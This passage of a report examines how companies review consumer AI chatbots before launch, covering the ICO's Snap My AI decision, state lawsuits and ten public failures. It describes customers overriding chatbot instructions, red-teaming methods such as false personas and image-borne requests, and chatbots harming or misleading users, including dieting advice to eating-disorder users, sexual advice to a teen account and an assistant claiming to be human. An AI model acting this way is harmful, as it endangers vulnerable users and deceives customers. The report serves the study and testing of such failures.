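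The early DPIAs also failed to keep up with changes to the product. When users first opened My AI, they saw a notice telling them not to share confidential or sensitive information, and Snap listed this instruction as a safeguard in its first three assessments. Between May and December 2023, the instruction was on a support page instead of in the notice, and users were unlikely to check that page before confiding in the chatbot. Snap did not record why it had moved the instruction. Yet it was keeping a daily log of problems with the chatbot's replies, which the ICO cited as evidence that users were revealing details such as their ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Snap introduced a revised notice on Apple devices on 18 December and on Android devices on 22 December, about four weeks after the date of the assessment that relied on it.

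That revised notice is some evidence that the investigation changed the product as well as the paperwork. Snap also told the ICO in February 2024 that parents could now switch My AI off for their teenagers, a year after the first teenagers had received it. Both changes are useful, but they affect what people know about the chatbot and who can use it. To control the replies, Snap mainly relied on instructing the model to answer teenagers suitably. The ICO's published decision describes no measurement of how often the model did so.

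### What the ICO decided

Stephen Almond signed the decision on 21 May 2024, and the ICO published it on 19 June. The ICO concluded that, as of 22 November 2023, Snap had a DPIA that met the legal requirements. It also concluded that Snap had not broken its duty to consult the regulator before launch, because it accepted that Snap had never actually judged the residual risk to be high. The ICO therefore had no grounds for the enforcement notice it had proposed.

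In its final decision, the ICO did not assess whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data, kept data too long, or complied with data protection law more generally. It also made no final finding on whether the assessment Snap had on launch day was good enough. The ICO had provisionally said it was not, and in the final decision it called the risk assessments in the first four versions "cursory", but it based the outcome on the fifth. The ICO therefore neither found Snap's launch unlawful nor cleared My AI as safe.

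Boardman distinguishes an enforcement notice from a penalty. A regulator uses an enforcement notice to make a company do something, and Snap had already done it by November. A fine or a reprimand punishes past conduct, so later improvement does not rule one out, but the ICO imposed neither in this decision.

The legal test also limits what the outcome shows about safety. The ICO quoted a High Court ruling that a company carrying out a DPIA must exercise reasonable judgment after reasonable enquiry. A company can pass that test even if its chatbot gives children bad advice, provided it has thought properly about the risk and what to do about it. The ICO examined Snap's reasoning and did not report any tests of My AI.

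### What Utah and West Virginia allege

The two American cases deal more directly with testing, but so far they consist of allegations. Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025 under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws. Most of the complaint concerns other parts of Snapchat, such as disappearing messages and features that the state calls addictive. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection also alleges that Snap tested My AI for an unusually short time, released it without sufficient safeguards, and assured the public that it was safe.

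Utah first published the complaint with most of Snap's internal statements blacked out, then made most of them public in July 2025. According to the state's press release, reproduced in Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*, senior engineering managers at Snap called the rollout "reckless" because My AI had not been tested enough. Employees also warned that My AI "hallucinates answers" and "can be tricked into saying just about anything".

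The employees' warning is weaker evidence against Snap than it looks, because Snap publicly disclosed the same weakness in almost the same words on launch day, although a child may not have understood the disclaimer. "Reckless" is more damaging, because it is a judgement of the company's conduct, apparently by people who knew how Snap built software. But the press release doesn't give the date of the remark, the names of the managers or the rest of the conversation, and Utah chose which words to highlight.

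Utah also ran its own tests, which offer evidence on whether My AI improved. When a test account with a stated age of 15 asked how to flirt with an adult Spanish teacher, the chatbot suggested asking him to meet outside school and, when pressed, supplied a sexual remark to make to him. When another tester claimed to be 12 and then eight, both below Snapchat's minimum age of 13, My AI asked what the eight-year-old liked to do for fun. The state also found that restarting the app let a user reach the chatbot without tapping "okay" on the opening notice. It says it discovered this in the four months before it sued, well after Snap had revised the notice for the fifth DPIA.

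One side in a lawsuit selected these conversations. Utah doesn't say how many attempts they took, and it didn't repeat the 2023 tests, so they can't show whether My AI had become better or worse. If the transcripts are accurate, though, My AI could still fail seriously after Snap had written an assessment that satisfied a regulator. The Spanish teacher conversation is particularly bad for Snap's approach because the account's stated age was 15 and Snap's age signal exists to prevent replies like that one.

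Snap's public answer has been general. News From The States' *Previously redacted details in Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025) reported that Snap said it had added safety and privacy protections to My AI since April 2023 and was continuing to monitor it. When Utah published the previously redacted passages, a Snap spokesperson referred to a statement from June saying that Snap has "no higher priority" than its users' safety. That statement was a month old, so it could not have been a response to the word "reckless".

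Snap made a fuller case in a federal lawsuit filed against Utah officials on 19 June 2025, 11 days before the state sued the company. Snap's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) says the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in recent years on moderation, trust and safety, and work with law enforcement. It also says Snap had doubled its trust and safety team since 2020 and tripled the team that deals with law enforcement. Parents could block My AI from replying to their children. Snap also argued that Utah was trying to impose age checks through a lawsuit after a federal court had already found them likely to be unconstitutional.

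The spending is better evidence against the charge that Snap doesn't care about safety than against the charge about My AI. Most of the measures Snap listed deal with what users send or show one another. Reviewing reported photographs and messages is important, but it is different from testing a language model before launch, and Snap did not say how many people did that testing.

Federal judge Jill Parrish dismissed Snap's suit against Utah on 24 March 2026. She declined to interfere with the state's own case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026), and found that Utah had not sued in bad faith, according to MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026). The ruling left Utah free to pursue its claims but did not decide whether any of them are true. The Utah Attorney General's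 *Social media litigation* timeline lists no outcome for the state's case against Snap.

West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. McElhinny (2026) reported in *West Virginia attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths* that the case is mainly about sexual extortion and came shortly before the anniversary of a 15-year-old victim's death. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) summarises the claims about My AI, which are a smaller part of the case. The state alleges that Snap released the chatbot to everyone after only brief testing. It also criticises the earlier release to subscribers, who included thousands of teenagers, and quotes Snap's description of Snapchat+ as a way to "test new features at scale".

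West Virginia is treating Snap's limited first release of My AI as misconduct, though Snap could present it as caution. Both descriptions fit the facts, but Snap would have a much better defence if it had started with adults.

The second lawsuit, filed by West Virginia, adds limited evidence because it relies, like Utah's, on The Washington Post's 2023 test. West Virginia also cites reported tests in which My AI claimed to be a real 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old. Its dates are more accurate than those of Utah, which placed the introduction of My AI in May 2023, more than two months after subscribers received it. The attorney general's announcement included no response from Snap, and the claims remain unproven.

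Pennsylvania also sued Snap, in August 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Announces Lawsuit Against Snapchat* describes the case as being about compulsive use and the way Snapchat appears in app stores. It doesn't support counting Pennsylvania as a third state that alleges poor testing of My AI.

### Which parts of review capacity were missing

Snap left too little time for its assessment, with only a weekend between the date on its first DPIA and the launch. After the ICO explained what was wrong, Snap took almost seven weeks to produce a version that met the legal standard, even with outside lawyers and a working product to examine. At that pace, Snap would have had to begin a proper assessment almost as soon as it had the idea in January, and keep revising it as engineers designed the feature. The dates are weaker evidence of how long Snap tested the chatbot's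 replies, which the states complain about, because that testing is separate from the DPIA.

Snap already had some of the missing information. Its data scientists had the user numbers that the early DPIAs lacked, and staff were logging faulty replies while the assessment still contained almost nothing about the sensitive data in those replies. Snap's assessors needed to ask their colleagues, which is a much easier problem to fix than a supplier that won't disclose how its model behaves. Information from OpenAI is harder to judge. Utah quotes a report in which OpenAI warned of "significant and novel safety challenges" with its GPT-4 model, but the report is dated 27 March 2023, after Snap released My AI to subscribers but before it released the feature to everyone.

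Snap probably had the skill to do privacy work, since it produced a good assessment of the same feature within nine months, though its lawyers may deserve some of the credit. It is unknown whether Snap had people in February 2023 who knew how to test a language model, or how many staff reviewed My AI.

The most important thing to establish would be who had the authority to stop the launch. Snap gave the ICO a list of the senior executives and teams involved in the decision to introduce My AI, but the ICO did not publish it or say who had that authority. The managers' "reckless" remark could help, depending on when they made it. If they made it before 27 February, either Snap launched over the objections of senior engineers or nobody passed those objections on. If they made it between the two launches, the same question arises about April, by which time Snap also had the press tests. A remark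 made after April might be only hindsight. Even an early remark wouldn't prove that the managers were right, since executives sometimes consider an objection fairly and disagree.

Neither the ICO nor the states have published a test plan from before the launch, the results of any tests, or a failure rate at which Snap would not have launched My AI. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether Snap missed the faults that The Washington Post found or knew about them and launched anyway. Utah's lawsuit is the most likely way for such records to become public, because the state already has some of Snap's internal messages and will have to prove its claims about testing if the case goes to trial.

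## Failures in customer service, shopping, news and games

Snap's risk assessments became public because a regulator examined them. Outsiders usually learn how well a company reviewed a feature only when it fails in front of customers. Ten of the better documented failures between 2023 and 2026 had five main causes: the model stated something false, the company had not limited what the chatbot would do, customers overrode the chatbot's instructions, a change after launch altered its behaviour, or the feature worked as the company intended, but the intention was bad.

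Whether a modest review would have found a fault depends on the fault's cause. In such a review, two people might spend a week before launch holding a few hundred conversations with the feature, some of them deliberately awkward, using no special tools. A colleague from outside the project would read a one-page description and raise any objections. Almost any company has the resources for this, and it would probably have exposed most of the ten faults.

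### The model stated something false

In December 2024, Apple extended its notification summaries to iPhones worldwide. One summary, attributed to the BBC, stated that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself, though he was alive and in prison. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Another summary named Luke Littler as the winner of a darts final he had not yet played, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*.

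Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, described how Apple's feature had shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". The example suggests that such errors can arise when a summary leaves out an important word. Willison understood that Apple's own small model wrote the summaries on the phone, so the error probably did not come from a rented model, but a company renting one would face the same problem.

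Summaries are easier to check than conversation because the tester has the original text. If one summary in 1,000 was seriously wrong, a tester would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 17 hours. If the rate was one in 100,000, it would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year. A modest review would therefore have found the fault only if it was fairly common, or if the testers had picked headlines where a lost word does the most damage, such as those about deaths, arrests and court cases. A tester with some news experience would probably have picked those headlines.

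The Washington Post tested "Your Personal Podcast" for false statements, found a great many, and launched it anyway in December 2025. Two synthetic hosts discuss roughly four stories chosen for the listener. The Post developed the podcast under an agreement with the voice company ElevenLabs, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. One language model turns an article into a script and a second checks the script for accuracy, according to Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product, in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025).

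*'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) reports the results of the Post's internal tests. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed to meet the standard for publication. Staff described invented or misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Even at the 68% failure rate, somebody who read three scripts would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one that failed. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much. The product review team still recommended a release, with a label warning of errors.

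The Post's defence is partly justified. The testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so the figures overstate the share with serious errors. A spokesperson also said that the podcast was still in beta, a trial version, and that the company fully launches only products that succeed in beta. But the podcast was already available to registered users of the app, and the Post planned to promote it with notifications. The Post also advised listeners in the app to check what they heard against the source material, which removes much of the convenience of a podcast.

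The Post spent about six months developing the podcasts, much longer than Snap had for My AI. Its reviewers were also able to find the faults and describe them plainly, but they either could not stop the launch or did not want to. The Post kept the podcasts running after staff objected, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026) described the Post as still experimenting with them in May.

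An AI agent can also repeat a company's own mistake. In 2026, the toilet paper seller Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription costing $66 for 48 rolls would soon cost $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer queried the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it and apologised for "unclear messaging", according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The company said it had found and corrected the root cause, but the published explanation doesn't identify it.

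The agent may have had no information about the price except the mistaken email, in which case agreeing with it was the most plausible continuation. An agent that took every price from the billing system could have contradicted the email. Testers could not have been expected to foresee this typo, but they could have quoted ten wrong prices to the agent and counted how often it agreed. A modest review that included this test would probably have found the weakness. Companies had reason to run such a review, because two years earlier a Canadian tribunal had held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice.

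### The company did not limit the task

The New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched its Savey Meal-bot in June 2023 to suggest recipes for leftovers. Pekic, in *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste*, identified the model as "ChatGPT-3", presumably one of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Customers soon entered household products as well as food. The bot gave them recipes for chlorine gas, "poison bread sandwiches" and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*. Next Nature reported that the bot recommended serving the chlorine gas cold.

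PAK'nSAVE said that "a small minority" had used the tool inappropriately. That is fair, since people who enter bleach aren't looking for a meal to cook. But a supermarket has a list of the foods it sells, and ordinary software could have rejected any ingredient that wasn't on it. Like Snap's term list, this check would not have depended on the model following an instruction.

The bot also shows why testers should choose their inputs deliberately. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), the company's own page, later reported that the tool had created about 88,300 different recipes before the company retired it in March 2025. Press accounts named about five dangerous or revolting ones, or roughly one in 18,000. This is not a failure rate, because nobody counted the bad recipes that went unreported and the company changed the tool during that period. Still, a tester who entered only ordinary leftovers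 might have read thousands of recipes without finding a problem, whereas typing "bleach" could have revealed one within a minute. A modest review would almost certainly have included someone who tried such an input.

The company's only comment on testing, quoted by Gizmodo, was that this was "an ongoing learning process for us and the AI tech". A notice on the tool warned that no human reviewed the recipes and that PAK'nSAVE did not promise they were "suitable for consumption". The company was honest about this, but it left customers to check whether the recipes were safe.

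In March 2026, the customer service agent of Chipotle, the American restaurant chain, showed a harmless version of the same fault when it answered programming questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) pointed out that the main risk was paying for irrelevant replies. In the article, the analyst Ian Jacobs advised companies to enforce limits "at the product level, not just in the prompt". A separate program could sort incoming messages into orders, store information, loyalty points and everything else, and send only the first three to the model. The sorting program will make mistakes too, so a customer with an unusual but genuine problem needs a way to reach a person.

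### Customers overrode the instructions

In December 2023, Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe SUV for $1. The dealership did not honour the deal, according to CX Foundation. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its game Fortnite that could talk aloud with players, using Google's Gemini model and an ElevenLabs voice. Players quickly got it to swear.

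A modest review would have found both weaknesses, because members of the public found them using only a chat window or a microphone, but it would not have found every way to exploit them. Microsoft's red team reached a similar conclusion about its own products. Amazon has far more engineers than a car dealership, yet CX Foundation reported in March 2026 that users could still steer Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, away from shopping two years after its launch.

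A company should therefore assume that somebody will override the instructions, and should limit what can happen next. The dealership's chatbot could agree to a sale but could not hand over a car, so a person was able to stop the deal. If a chatbot could issue refunds without approval, the same trick would cost the company money. A term list like Snap's could catch Vader's swear words before the voice model speaks them.

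### A change after launch altered the behaviour

A review before launch is little help if somebody later replaces what the reviewers tested. Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, to help prevent eating disorders. The version they studied could give only replies that people had written in advance. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

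In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The conversation soon turned to weight loss, and Tessa suggested that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. This is common dieting advice, but it is dangerous for many of the people Tessa was meant to help. NEDA was already closing its telephone helpline, and a few days before the conversation it had announced plans to replace the helpline's staff with Tessa (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). NEDA later said that the two decisions were separate.

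Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both statements could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer earlier in 2023, while Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had a warning months before Maxwell's conversation.

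An even earlier complaint, in October 2022, was that Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks. Rauws said the text was prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original research team, denied that her team had written it. A dated record of changes to the script could have settled the question.

Tessa's generated dieting advice came from a feature added after its original launch, so a review before that launch would not have found it. A simple check after launch would have detected the change. Every reply from the original chatbot came from a finite list, so a program could have asked Tessa a few questions each day and compared the answers with that list. Any new sentence would have shown that somebody had altered the system. Thompson said that NEDA's resources were limited, but this check would have used very little of them. Comparing answers with a list works only for prewritten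 chatbots, but companies that use generative ones can still repeat a fixed set of risky questions and have a person read the answers.

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel delivery firm DPD, couldn't get past its chatbot to a person, so he asked it to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. It did both. CX Foundation treats this as a user overriding the chatbot's instructions, while DPD blamed a faulty system update. If DPD was right, the chatbot could have passed testing at launch and still needed retesting after the update. DPD did not say whether anyone had retested it.

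The change may also come from a company that customers have never heard of. McLaughlin and Holmes reported in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that Sierra, a startup that provides chatbots to businesses, had apologised to the clothing retailer Gap. A retailer that buys from such a vendor may depend on both the vendor and its model supplier, and either can change the product. The retailer therefore needs a contract that requires notice of changes, and a way to detect changes made without notice.

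### The feature worked as planned

Some failures came from software that worked as the company intended. Grammarly, a writing tool owned by a company now called Superhuman, offered paying users an "Expert Review" of their work, with AI feedback "inspired" by well-known academics and authors, living and dead. Superhuman had not asked the experts. The Verge, whose editor-in-chief was one of those experts, reported on the feature on 6 March 2026. The journalist Julia Angwin then filed a proposed class action alleging that Superhuman used authors' names and identities without consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026).

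Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said Grammarly's tool was meant to help users find influential perspectives and help experts build relationships with their fans (Engadget, *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers*, 2026). Another executive admitted in a statement, "we clearly missed the mark" (reproduced in beSpacific, *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission*).

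Testing the model's replies would not have fixed this feature, but the colleague reading the one-page description could have caught the problem by asking whether the experts had agreed. Somebody at the company probably did notice it, because the product carried a disclaimer, which Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes, that naming an expert did not indicate "any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement". If so, the company found the fault in review and settled for a disclaimer instead of asking the experts' permission.

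In February 2026, Olive, the telephone assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking about its mother when callers gave their date of birth. One customer said that Olive kept claiming to be a real person and described memories of its mother's "angry voice", according to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Woolworths blamed deliberate scripting, though most people had assumed that the model was making things up, as The Sizzle reported. On testing, the company cited only Olive's record. A spokesperson said that the assistant had been in use since 2018 and that customers had liked its personality, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*.

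The company's explanation accounts for the birthday lines better than for a claim to be human, if Olive made one. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, links the behaviour to an upgrade that used Google's Gemini, but its entry relies on a single report. Lines that had seemed charming in an obviously mechanical assistant may have become unsettling in a more fluent one, in which case the upgrade was part of the cause. Either way, a tester who called once and gave a date of birth would probably have noticed the problem.

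### Minor failures, soon repaired

The companies' best reply is that most of these failures were minor and quickly fixed. Nobody bought a car for $1, and DPD was only embarrassed. The available accounts of the Meal-bot don't report that anyone drank the mixture that produces chlorine gas. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix failures quickly. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported a wave of cancellations after the customer support AI of Cursor, a programming tool, misled users in April 2025. On this view, a longer review would have delayed useful products to prevent a few embarrassing incidents.

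The record of repairs gives this reply a good deal of support:

| Feature | Time from complaint or publicity to action | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Less than 24 hours after NEDA received Maxwell's screenshots | Took it offline |
| Savey Meal-bot | No clear date | Altered it and kept it running until 2025 |
| Chevrolet dealer's chatbot | No clear date | Declined to honour the sale |
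| DPD's chatbot | Soon after the customer's post | Corrected it |
| Apple's summaries | About a month | Suspended them for news and entertainment apps |
| Fortnite's Darth Vader | About half an hour, according to Epic | Changed the game |
| The Post's podcasts | No withdrawal | Kept them running with a warning |
| Olive | Roughly two to four weeks | Removed the birthday lines |
| Grammarly's Expert Review | Five days | Disabled it |
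| Who Gives A Crap's agent | "Immediately", according to the company | Shut it down |

But these times mostly start from a complaint or press report, and customers had been using the features for longer. Cass had added Tessa's generative feature by the end of 2022, at least five months before NEDA took the chatbot down. Expert Review launched in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), so it ran for at least two months before The Verge's report.

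The failures also vary in severity. CX Foundation suggests that a failure becomes a serious matter of trust only if it concerns prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. That rule is sensible for a shop, but under it a recipe for poison gas would not count as serious. Tessa is the clearest exception to the companies' reply, because its users probably included people for whom ordinary dieting advice was harmful. A false news alert can also hurt someone who isn't a customer, as Apple's did when it reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

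### What a list of failures cannot show

Ten failures don't show how often such features fail, because nobody knows how many companies have launched one. Ten failures would be 10% of 100 comparable features, but 0.1% of 10,000. The news also leaves out features that work, such as a chatbot that has correctly answered questions about parcels for three years.

Unreported harm distorts the picture in the other direction. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and Gizmodo reported Maxwell's point that outsiders cannot tell how many received similar advice. The Who Gives A Crap customer queried the price because it had apparently more than doubled, and might have paid if the typo had added only 5%. Subscription Insider's *Revolut AI Misfires as Subscribers Try to Downgrade After Plan Change* describes a customer of the financial company Revolut who needed to know whether leaving a paid plan would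 cost more. A customer who gets the wrong answer may stay on the plan and never learn of the mistake.

People also share funny failures much more widely than dull ones. In 2025 Virgin Money's chatbot objected to the word "virgin", and trade writers still retell the story. A chatbot's rude poem gets shared because it is entertaining and fits in a screenshot, but few people would bother to share a slightly wrong refund deadline. Anyone who planned a safety review around the famous cases would spend too much time checking for swearing and not enough checking what the chatbot tells customers about fees.

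Some of the people who publicise failures sell products meant to prevent them. The post about Chipotle's chatbot came from the chief executive of Docket, which CX Foundation lists among the suppliers of testing tools. The fault was real, since Chipotle fixed it, but a company that sells testing tools has more reason to look for faults than to announce that a competitor's chatbot works. The same caution applies to a 2026 survey by Sinch, which sells customer communications software. An article published by Stacker used the survey to argue that about three-quarters of AI customer service agents are taken offline after launch. A "rollback" in such a survey could mean anything from a dangerous failure to a minor adjustment.

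Other cases are too poorly documented to count. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal article, cites an anonymous Reddit post about a chatbot that offered a customer 80% off an order worth more than £8,000. Neither the company nor a news organisation appears to have confirmed the incident, though it may well have happened. Incident databases can preserve such reports for later investigation, but the number of entries depends on how many people report incidents and what the editors accept. A rising total could therefore reflect more failures or just more attention.

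The list is especially unreliable as evidence about safety review. Outsiders exposed nine of the ten faults, and only the Post's internal tests became public, through a leak. When a review works, the company fixes the fault before launch and nobody outside hears about it, so the list can't show how often companies find their own mistakes. To find out how much review helps, researchers would need to compare features that companies tested thoroughly with similar ones that they barely tested, including those in both groups that never failed.

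## How thoroughly companies test before launch

Companies do most of their testing in private, so there is little public evidence of how often they catch faults before customers do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gives this confidentiality as one reason for interviewing 22 practitioners instead of watching them work. The public record consists mainly of Microsoft's account of its own methods, interviews with testers elsewhere, a classroom experiment and a few company figures.

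### Red teaming a product, step by step

Suppose a retailer whose products include food supplements has built a shopping assistant on a rented model. A thorough red team would test it in seven steps, most of which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe from their work at Microsoft.

1. **Choose the harms and the users.** Microsoft's team starts from the damage that could occur and works back to how somebody might cause it. For the retailer, one such harm is that a customer stops taking a medicine because the assistant recommended a supplement instead. The customer might be a prankster, or might simply be unable to afford the prescription. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it, though most research assumes an attacker.
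2. **Write the attacks.** A tester might claim to be a nurse, plead poverty, or ask for a dose as if everybody knew that the supplement replaced insulin. Plain wording often works as well as attacks that software computes from the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually can't see anyway. Testers should try every kind of input, too. One Microsoft model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers wrote the same request on a picture.
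3. **Run them by hand and by machine.** A person can follow up an odd reply, while software can reword an attack and send it hundreds of times, which matters if it works only one time in 50. Microsoft gives away a tool for this called PyRIT. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), written by the developers of another such tool, reports 7,727 trials against a Meta model in about three hours.
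4. **Grade the replies.** The team has to decide what counts as a failure, preferably before it sees the replies. Microsoft lets AI grade simple matters such as hate speech but relies on experts for medicine. Grading can easily take longer than attacking. The three hours of trials on Meta's model produced 232 findings that the software classed as critical, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 19 hours to check them.
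5. **Repair the product.** The retailer could change the system prompt, add a filter, or send all questions about medicines to a pharmacist.
6. **Retest it.** Testers repeat the old attacks, add new variants and also ask ordinary questions, because a repair can cause a new fault. The assistant may now refuse to sell vitamin C.
7. **Repeat all this after each change of model.** The same goes for changes to the prompt or the filters. Testers can do it cheaply only if they saved the exact attacks and recorded which version they tested.

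### What testers say about their work

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 such operations on over 100 products. Its members posed as users who were grieving or who talked about harming themselves, and they were working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. This is far more testing than most retailers could do. But Microsoft staff wrote the paper about their own work, and it doesn't report how many products failed or whether a finding ever delayed a launch.

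The red team's methods were not the norm even at Microsoft. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and surveyed 332 about adding language models to products. Only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating them.

Van der Maden's team interviewed 19 practitioners in 2025, most of whom built products on models they accessed through an API. Many relied on "vibe checks", trying the product and judging by feel. The researchers defend these as a reasonable response to unpredictable software. They were more worried that teams found faults and then couldn't tell whether the cause was the prompt, the documents the system looked up, or the model. A company using another company's model is badly placed to find out. If a shopping assistant gives dangerous advice about a supplement, the cause might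 be the manufacturer's product description, and rewriting the system prompt won't reliably fix that.

Some obstacles to testing are organizational. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Five were university researchers, and others tested products for online shopping, fashion, social media and schools. Red teaming often began only after engineers had built the software, according to 11 interviewees, and sometimes just before release, according to four. Serious flaws are expensive to fix by then. One tester's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win, to avoid trouble later. Another team broke into the back end of a weather prediction system, and furious managers ordered it to stop.

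The tests were often narrow as well. A tester at a social media company checked whether a comment-writing bot used words from an assigned list, and an outside expert working on a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

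Seventeen interviews can show that such pressure exists but not how common it is, especially since Ren and colleagues found some interviewees through others. Chinese content rules probably explain many of the word lists. The lateness is less likely to be specific to China, since *PersonaTeaming* (2026) also describes industry red teaming as competing for time and attention within release cycles.

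Most of Ren's testers hoped for good automated tools but distrusted the ones they had. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) measured what AI help can add. Three of the eight authors work at eBay. In February 2026, 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, attacked a shopping assistant the researchers had built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each student had 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half worked with the AI first.

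The average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Altogether, the students recorded 11 successes without help, about one for every 77 minutes of testing, and 51 with help, about one for every 17 minutes.

Some of that gain may come from the grading. The students themselves judged whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted round they could see the AI's verdict. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges. In 96% of those, the students chose the same category of failure as the AI, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. But they counted only 51 attacks as successful, so they didn't treat every flag as a success. The assistant they attacked also had only a short system prompt, so its failure rates don't apply to a real shop's assistant.

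For a small company, the most useful result may be that 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either round. The retailer learns very little if one untrained colleague spends 24 minutes trying to break its assistant and fails.

Park and colleagues then showed the results to four people who evaluate AI in e-commerce. The four wanted to see what the testers had covered as well as what they had found, and to repeat a successful attack after a fix. One described testing higher-risk systems periodically, fixing them, and running the tests again. Another warned that AI-written attacks tend to "converge upon averages", so a company that relies on them may keep testing the same few ideas. Four people can't represent an industry, but their routine is much more systematic than judging a system by general impression.

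### The numbers companies publish

Consumer companies publish very few test results. The best-known figure is Snap's statement that 0.01% of My AI's responses were non-conforming. Snap measured this on real conversations after launch and didn't say how many responses it examined, so the figure's precision is unknown. If Snap found one non-conforming response in 10,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0003% to 0.056%. If it found 100 in a million, the range would be much narrower, roughly 0.008% to 0.012%.

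Snap (2024) later disclosed more than 2,500 hours of red teaming with HackerOne, a company that organises outside hackers to test software. That is over a year of full-time work for one person. The testing covered image models, not My AI, and Snap did not report what it found. It also said that every prompt behind its image-generating Lenses goes through a safety review before release.

The Washington Post is the only consumer company discussed here whose failure rate before launch is known. Most scripts failed in its podcast tests, according to results that Tani obtained and the Post had not chosen to publish. Companies have an understandable reason to keep such figures private, because publishing them invites bad headlines while competitors stay silent. Without the figures, customers can't tell which companies tested well and which barely tested.

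### What a clean test proves

Failures as common as the Post's show up almost at once. Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose the retailer holds 3,000 test conversations that match what its customers will ask, and finds no failures. If the conversations are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

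$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

If a retailer tests 3,000 conversations and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that no more than about one conversation in 1,000 fails. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the retailer would need three million test conversations without a failure. Even 3,000 would take one person 150 hours at three minutes each.

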